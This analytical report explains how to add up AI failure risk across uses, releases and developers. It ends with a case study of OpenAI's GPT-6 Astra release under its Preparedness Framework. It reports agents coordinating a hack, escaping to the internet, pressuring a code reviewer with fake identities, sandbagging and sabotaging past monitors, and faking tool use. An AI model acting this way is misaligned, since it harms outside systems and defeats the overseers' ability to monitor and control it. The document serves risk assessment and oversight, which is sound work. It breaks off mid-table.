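A laboratory trial measures what people can do with a model's help. Most of a developer's own tests are narrower and measure how often the model does something it shouldn't, such as answering a dangerous question or attacking a computer outside its task. That failure rate applies to one use of one model. To get a total, the developer has to multiply the rate by the amount of use, add up the results across its products and releases, and decide how far the failures depend on one another.

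### Multiplying by use

Call the chance of failure in one use *p* and the number of uses *N*. The expected number of failures is *p* × *N*. If the uses are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a model that fails once in a million uses, this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
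| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly equal when the expected number is small, but not once it reaches one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat them as equal for a model that fails once per million queries and receives a million queries a day. Such a model fails once a day on average, but on 37% of days it doesn't fail at all. The expected number is useful for harms that society can absorb, but the chance of at least one matters more for a catastrophe, where one is already too many.

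A developer who tries 1,000 queries on this model has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures only rules out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, and people send language models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same point about agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. If a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure rate would produce many failures.

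A company's total has to cover every use of its models, including use by its own staff. The figures here are invented.

| Use | Uses a year | Serious failures | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 300 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 30 |
| Customers' agents | 1 billion | 1 in 50 million | 20 |
| The company's own agents | 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 50 |

Most failures do no lasting damage, but if one in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the company's yearly risk is about 1%. The agents its own staff use account for half of that risk despite doing very little of the work, because in this example staff use newer models with fewer filters. A risk estimate for a public release would leave these internal agents out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of one model at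 its public release.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

The formula also assumes that every use is equally risky. In practice, most of the risk may come from a few unusual queries. If query *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

Testers can measure these separate probabilities by repeating each query, because a language model's answers to the same query vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

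Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not appeared in a test. They measure each query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, rank the queries, and look at how fast the chance rises towards the top of the ranking. Specifically, they convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that near the top of the ranking the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

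ln S = aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

If we write the probabilities as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the number of zeros in the odds by the same factor. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, that factor is two.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces harm | Source |
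|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If testers had tried each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have found nothing. Yet the line predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that works once in ten tries. (Nobody has to collect 100 million answers to fill in the top row. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so multiplying these along a particular harmful sentence gives the chance of that sentence.)

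Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small sets of them to predict the risk of the riskiest query in much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were.

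The average error across those sizes was a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors were between two very small probabilities, and the average error was less than two percentage points. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. When 1,000 queries were used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 20 on average.

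These forecasts depend heavily on the few riskiest queries in the test. In the invented example, suppose the worst of the 1,000 queries had a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A line through the two test results would then predict a chance of 1 in 90 for 100,000 queries instead of 1 in 10.

The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who changes the wording after each refusal breaks that assumption, and so do ordinary users who find new uses for a more capable model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The line must also stay straight as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues tested this for increases of up to about a thousandfold, and suggest that reaching billions of queries needs only "slightly more extrapolation". But going from 1,000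 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and in one of their experiments the forecasts became less accurate as they extrapolated further.

Measuring the probabilities can take a lot of computation when testers have to sample whole answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, then give each harmful answer less weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model produces 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the query on the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)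 suggests using its own estimates of such probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

### Checking forecasts against real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how its models would behave with what they did after release. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

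The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts were right about the direction 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 was the fairest test because the team fixed those forecasts before looking at the results, although the team had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption works well when a new model behaves much like the old one, but it fails when behaviour changes, which is when forecasts matter most for a release decision. For eight of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change.

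The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. In 100 million replies, that would be 35,200 cases instead of 1,700. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

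Using real conversations also solves the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The measured failure rate would then be too low, and multiplying it by a billion uses would multiply the error by a billion too. When the team had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was similar to the rate for real ones.

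Researchers outside the company can run a less accurate version. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data.

None of this tests the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The simulation also left out business customers, programmers' agents and conversations with attached files, so its accuracy for chat is little evidence of its accuracy for riskier uses. A developer could combine the simulation with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, but they compared their forecasts only with larger sets of machine-written queries, not with real use.

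### Adding up releases

In the hypothetical release, safeguards kept the increase in the yearly chance of a 100,000-death disaster to 0.02 percentage points. If fifty releases each add that much, the yearly chance becomes

0.30% + 50 × 0.02% = 1.30%.

(Multiplying the chances of escaping each risk gives 1 − 0.997 × 0.9998⁵⁰, or 1.29%, so addition is close enough.) Expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,300 a year, and the chance of at least one such disaster in ten years rises from 3% to 12%. Each developer could correctly report that its release added only 20 expected deaths a year.

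The thirteen developers with published safety frameworks would together make more than fifty releases in a year if each made four. Even if every release met the limit of 0.01 points from the earlier example, the total risk would reach 0.80%.

A limit on each release also encourages small steps. A release that adds 0.10 points breaks a limit of 0.02, but five releases that add 0.02 points each stay within it. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes this argument and mentions the alternative of limiting how fast a developer may add risk. That limit would have to account for the number of developers, because ten developers each adding risk at the permitted rate would together add it ten times as fast.

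Simple addition can overstate the total if new models replace old ones. Suppose five companies make ten releases each, and every company withdraws its old model when the new one arrives. If each model adds 0.02 points compared with a world without any of that company's models, only five models count at any time and the total is 0.40%. If each model adds 0.02 points on top of its predecessor, each company's tenth model carries all ten increases, so the total is still 1.30% even after the other nine are withdrawn. A developer that uses its own previous model as the baseline is reporting this second kind of increase.

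Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. He also says that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers around 15,000 models that have been modified to remove their refusals. A developer that includes these open models in its baseline will find that its own release adds less risk.

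### Counting rivals' models in the baseline

Suppose two companies release similar models in the same month. Either model alone would raise the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.30% to 0.50%, and the other would add nothing further, because an attacker needs only one. If each company counts its rival's model in the baseline, both report an increase of zero, even though together they have added 0.20 percentage points.

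Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who studied companies' use of rivals as a baseline, compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Precautions at one mine wouldn't have saved the worker, but courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable. They also doubt that a rival's model makes a company's own safeguards pointless. An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, and may use the best-known one. If the company behind that model has relaxed its safeguards to match an obscure competitor's, it has helped an attacker who would never have used the competitor's model.

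A comment under *Marginal risk is BS* gives a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. The total risk is 89%. With only two developers it would be 86%, so each of the three can say that it adds less than three percentage points, and together those increases come to less than nine. Adding up each developer's increase gives nearly the total when the risks are small, but when they are large and overlap, somebody has to estimate the total directly.

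METR planned to do this for the risk of losing control of AI. Its *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. The first resulting report, in 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small group of agents without permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. These conclusions help in deciding what to monitor, but they don't include probabilities that could be added up.

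### Failures that share a cause

If fifty models each have a 0.02% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year. Whether the models fail together does not change that number, but it greatly changes the pattern of losses.

| | Independent failures | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disasters a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one | 1.0% | 0.02% |
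| Chance of ten or more | Almost zero | 0.02% |

A shared cause makes disasters rarer but much larger. If there is one, assuming independence overstates the chance of any disaster, for which it gives the highest figure in this table. It also understates the chance of fifty at once, when hospitals, police and security teams would be dealing with all of them.

The uses of a single model can also fail together. A model with a million uses a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate might fail about once a day. Or somebody might publish a way around its safeguards about once in 1,000 days, causing 1,000 failures that day and none on the others. The average is the same, but a developer who watched the model for a month would probably see about 30 failures in the first case and none in the second.

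Some evidence suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as possible reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Using a rival's model to monitor an agent may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

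The forecasting result is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks. If three good forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three miss by 70 points in the same direction, even though they share no flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement needs a standard for how much independent models would agree, and finds that the apparent similarity can almost vanish under a different standard. A risk estimate would need to measure whether the same attack or the same hard task makes several models fail.

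### The 2026 incidents

Hundreds of AI agents failed together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt says the investigation covered 7 to 13 July and that there were about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated test environment. They communicated through an unauthorised shared message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

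The failure rate was 58% (700 of 1,200). Because the agents were working together, this was closer to one event than to 1,200 separate trials, and one event is almost no evidence of how often such events will happen. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, but it assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply here.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI counted 19 such actions, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Harvard Gazette reports that agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into hundreds of company and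 government computer systems in the US and Australia during the year.

AISI's figures are the easiest to turn into a rate, because it published the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. For a small sample, a reasonable 95% interval comes from Wilson's formula,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. It gives 4.5% to 14%. The rate varied a great deal between models.

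| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14% |

The overall rate of 8.2% therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%.

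The intervals are also too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. If such links mean that the 122 runs contain only as much information as about 30 independent ones, the overall interval widens to 2.6%–23%.

Even a precise rate from this test wouldn't show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access, a combination that ordinary users don't get. The task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

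A developer could still use the test result as one factor in an estimate. Suppose one in 1,000 real tasks puts an agent under similar pressure, and the filters miss one unsanctioned action in 100. The rate per task would be

0.082 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 8 in 10 million,

or about 800 cases in a billion tasks. Both of the added figures are invented, and the filters' miss rate would be especially hard to measure, because an agent that is determined to finish its task may keep trying different routes.

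### Updating the rate

A company that already has an estimate shouldn't throw it away after an incident or ignore the incident. A standard method treats the old estimate as if it came from *a* failures in *b* uses. After *k* new failures in *n* new uses, the updated rate is

(a + k) / (b + n).

Suppose a company believed its agents would break into an outside system once in a million runs, and was about as sure of this as if it had seen one break-in in a million runs. It then sees three break-ins by its agents in 500,000 runs.

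| Assumption | Calculation | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate failures | (1 + 3) / 1.5 million | 1 in 375,000 |
| One failure with a shared cause | (1 + 1) / 1.5 million | 1 in 750,000 |
| Separate failures, but ten times as much earlier evidence | (10 + 3) / 10.5 million | 1 in 808,000 |

The company's estimate rises by a factor of 2.7, 1.3 or 1.2, depending on choices that can't be settled from the incident. The company should therefore write down how confident it is in its estimate before an incident happens, when it has less reason to protect its earlier figure. The calculation also assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, but the rate may change after the company adds controls or replaces the model.

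### Learning from near misses

Incidents that end without serious harm provide more information than a count of disasters does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them to estimate risk since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its programme shortly after Three Mile Island, following a 1978 recommendation. The programme's main purpose was to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a period, rather than the risk at each plant.

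The programme calculates how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. According to *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes), an event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability, or the increase in the chance of core damage, is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024, of which analysts screened out 141 and studied 24. An NRC review of an earlier decade lists 138 precursors and dates the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

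In the toy reactor from earlier, a leak happens once in 100 years and the emergency cooling then fails 5 times in 10,000, so each leak counts as 0.0005 of a core melt. In 1,000 reactor-years we would expect ten leaks, which add up to 0.005 of a melt, or one melt per 200,000 reactor-years. This is the same rate the event tree gave, but this estimate is based on events that actually happened.

Now suppose that one of the two pumps failed to start during one of those leaks. The reactor then depended on the other pump, which fails one time in 100, and on the starting signal, which fails 4 times in 10,000. This leak counts as 0.0104 of a melt, and the total for all ten rises to 0.0149, or one melt in 67,000 reactor-years. One near miss has tripled the estimate. The failure could be bad luck, or the pumps could be less reliable than the engineers thought. NASA's managers, by contrast, counted each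 safe return with eroded O-rings as evidence of safety.

An AI incident can count as a fraction of a disaster in the same way. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing changes, who refused. If one reviewer in 20 would have accepted the code, the attempt counts as 0.05 of a successful attack. The damage from a successful attack would need a separate estimate. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow, but nobody has measured how often reviewers give in to such an attempt, whereas reactor analysts have failure records for many of the pumps and valves that keep a mishap from becoming a meltdown.

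They also learn about near misses more regularly, because plants report them. AISI discovered its incident when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to catch the agents' behaviour as it happened, and it is now checking past tests for similar actions that nobody noticed.

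## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: deciding by capability thresholds

OpenAI's rules for releasing a model require the company to test what the model can do, compare the results with written descriptions of dangerous abilities, and add safeguards where the two match. They don't require it to calculate a total like the ones above. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under these rules in September 2026, two days after placing it in the rules' most dangerous category. The company published a lot about Astra's abilities and safeguards, but much less about how likely serious harm still was.

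### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover only "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be something people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria, but persuasion, which the earlier version covered, did not.

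| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
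| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

A model counts as High if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new one. OpenAI must have security controls while developing a model with High ability in biology or cybersecurity, and safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access. If the model has High cyber ability, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

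The original framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that these levels helped people place a model on a scale of danger. The scale also has no level above Critical, so a model far more capable than Astra would get the same label.

To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that it may have. It can follow these with slower work, such as attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and they treat the results as a lower bound on its capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which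 outside experts may advise. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards, which must assess the residual risk. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. In the earlier example of two companies with similar models, each could truthfully report that it had added no risk, because the other's model was already available.

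OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its published case for Astra, but the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework therefore effectively uses a fixed baseline in the past to define new harms, but can use a moving one, the present market, to set safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer whose rivals are careless, while a moving one allows "risk creep".

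### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability. It slowed the release without waiting for proof that Astra had this ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

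OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the company was already tightening its controls. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter rules. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. The framework prescribes a complete halt for a Critical model without specified safeguards, and OpenAI did less than that. It may not have broken its own rule, because the text can be read as applying either from the first suspicion or only from the formal finding.

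OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later it classified Astra using the April 2025 threshold wording.

OpenAI made that classification on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying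 computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, though it doesn't match the threshold exactly. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A stricter reader could have said that two is not many. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which the framework allows because the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, not only the scores. The same discretion would let a company that was short of money or behind a rival choose the less cautious reading.

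The rollout began on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the launch version helped with defensive tasks such as checking code for security but blocked the creation of exploits (working attacks on a flaw). OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

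### The residual risk that OpenAI claimed

In its announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither the announcement nor *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published at the launch, gives a probability of such harm. OpenAI did publish several failure rates, which could be used as inputs to an estimate.

On a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore gave in about a fifth as often (8.5% against 41%). But attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give

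1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attackers would also have to get past separate filters and account checks, and the test requests were much harder than ordinary ones. The true success rate could be far lower than 59%, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

Agents face a similar problem with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's internal tests. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%, but at that rate about 2,100 of every million similar attacks would still succeed.

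OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, where breaking in would have been a form of cheating. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, the 95% upper bound on Astra's true rate would be about 3%, by the rule of three. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

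The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in the AI Security Institute's simulations, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra took an unrequested harmful action in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test with tempting targets, Sol had done worse than Astra. Neither test alone shows how Astra behaves in general, and estimating the total risk would require knowing how often real tasks resemble each test.

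OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch Astra if it misbehaves. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. Constantin reports that the internal version of this monitoring examines every token (a word or piece of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. That is a serious expense for a company short of computing power, which is some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

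But Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, multiplying the chance of misbehaviour by the monitors' average miss rate could understate the risk of undetected misbehaviour, because the two may not be independent. Concealment can help a model do something forbidden, so the monitors may miss more in those cases.

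"Sufficiently minimize" is therefore compatible with very different amounts of risk. Suppose severe harm means a loss of $200 billion. A 1% yearly chance of that harm gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year, while a one-in-a-million yearly chance gives $200,000 a year. The framework specifies how bad a harm has to be but not how likely that harm is allowed to be, and a risk threshold needs both.

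### What thresholds do well

OpenAI still had good reasons to decide by capability. Testing whether an exploit runs gives a clear result, and other experts can repeat the test. There is no comparable test for the chance that somebody will use Astra to cause $200 billion of damage.

Developers can also apply thresholds quickly. OpenAI went from its first warning to a formal classification in 25 days. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and the results came months later. A developer that had to finish a trial of that size before acting would either hold every model back for months or, more likely, release it before the trial was finished.

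The greatest advantage of a threshold is that a company can set it without loss data, which for Critical-level cyberattacks would exist only after the harm had occurred. OpenAI described Critical cyber ability before any of its models had it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and considers it particularly valuable for risks that haven't yet appeared.

A probability would also have been hard to produce. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't show how much further the model's ability goes, and a perfect score in SaferAI's cybercrime model has the same problem. OpenAI could still have published a wide probability range with its assumptions, which would have shown readers which assumption mattered most.

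### The same ability with different risks

The main objection to capability thresholds is that risk depends on more than capability. The following invented figures describe three ways of releasing the same model. One user in 100,000 wants to cause severe harm, and each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of succeeding if no safeguard stops them.

| Release | Expected attackers | Chance that safeguards fail | Yearly chance of severe harm |
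|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers, no filters | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00001% |
| 100 million users, working filters | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 million users, filters bypassed | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |

The risk varies by a factor of 100,000 across the rows, though the model would be Critical in all of them. Careful vetting of the testers would widen the gap. If the developer had set a limit of 0.01 percentage points, as in the hypothetical release, the middle option would just meet it. Doubling the number of users would then push the risk over the limit, even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

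OpenAI's framework addresses part of this problem. Crossing the threshold only triggers a review, in which the Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards for the specific release OpenAI proposes. This is why a few testers could use functions that the public could not. The Frontier Model Forum likewise separates the threshold for identifying a dangerous ability from the threshold for deciding whether a release with safeguards is acceptable. Deciding whether a release is acceptable requires a measure of risk, but OpenAI's framework offers only the words "sufficiently minimize".

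The review can also go out of date. OpenAI must repeat it if the conditions of release change significantly. Its examples include letting users retrain the model, publishing the model's files and adding major features, but not growth in the number of users. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day creates far more exposure than a chatbot that answers when someone types, although the underlying model has the same cyber ability. OpenAI did document the new product, but an outsider would also want to know how much the extra running time adds to total exposure.

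A threshold protects people only if the developer notices that a model has reached it. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. In any system that adds safeguards according to ability, one mistake about ability can leave several of them off at once. A developer can reduce this danger by acting before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, or by requiring some protections for every model regardless of test results.

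### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

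The capability thresholds alone could not have separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had already released a model at the highest level, so an equally capable successor would have needed no new category. The models differed in how they tended to behave, and OpenAI's tests of behaviour could stop a release even though the company had no estimate of the probability of harm for either model. This counts in favour of its process, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether GPT-6 Astra had passed comfortably or only just.

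IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, describes how a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet on 20 September. OpenAI had restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in to prevent such access. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

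### From a threshold to a safety case

By November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a capability threshold, a safety case starts from the conclusion the developer wants to defend and then sets out every claim that conclusion depends on.

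OpenAI's framework already lists claims of this kind, for example that attackers can't get past the refusals or that monitors will catch them before they do too much damage. A rough safety case for Astra's public release could use the evidence from September.

| Claim | Published evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
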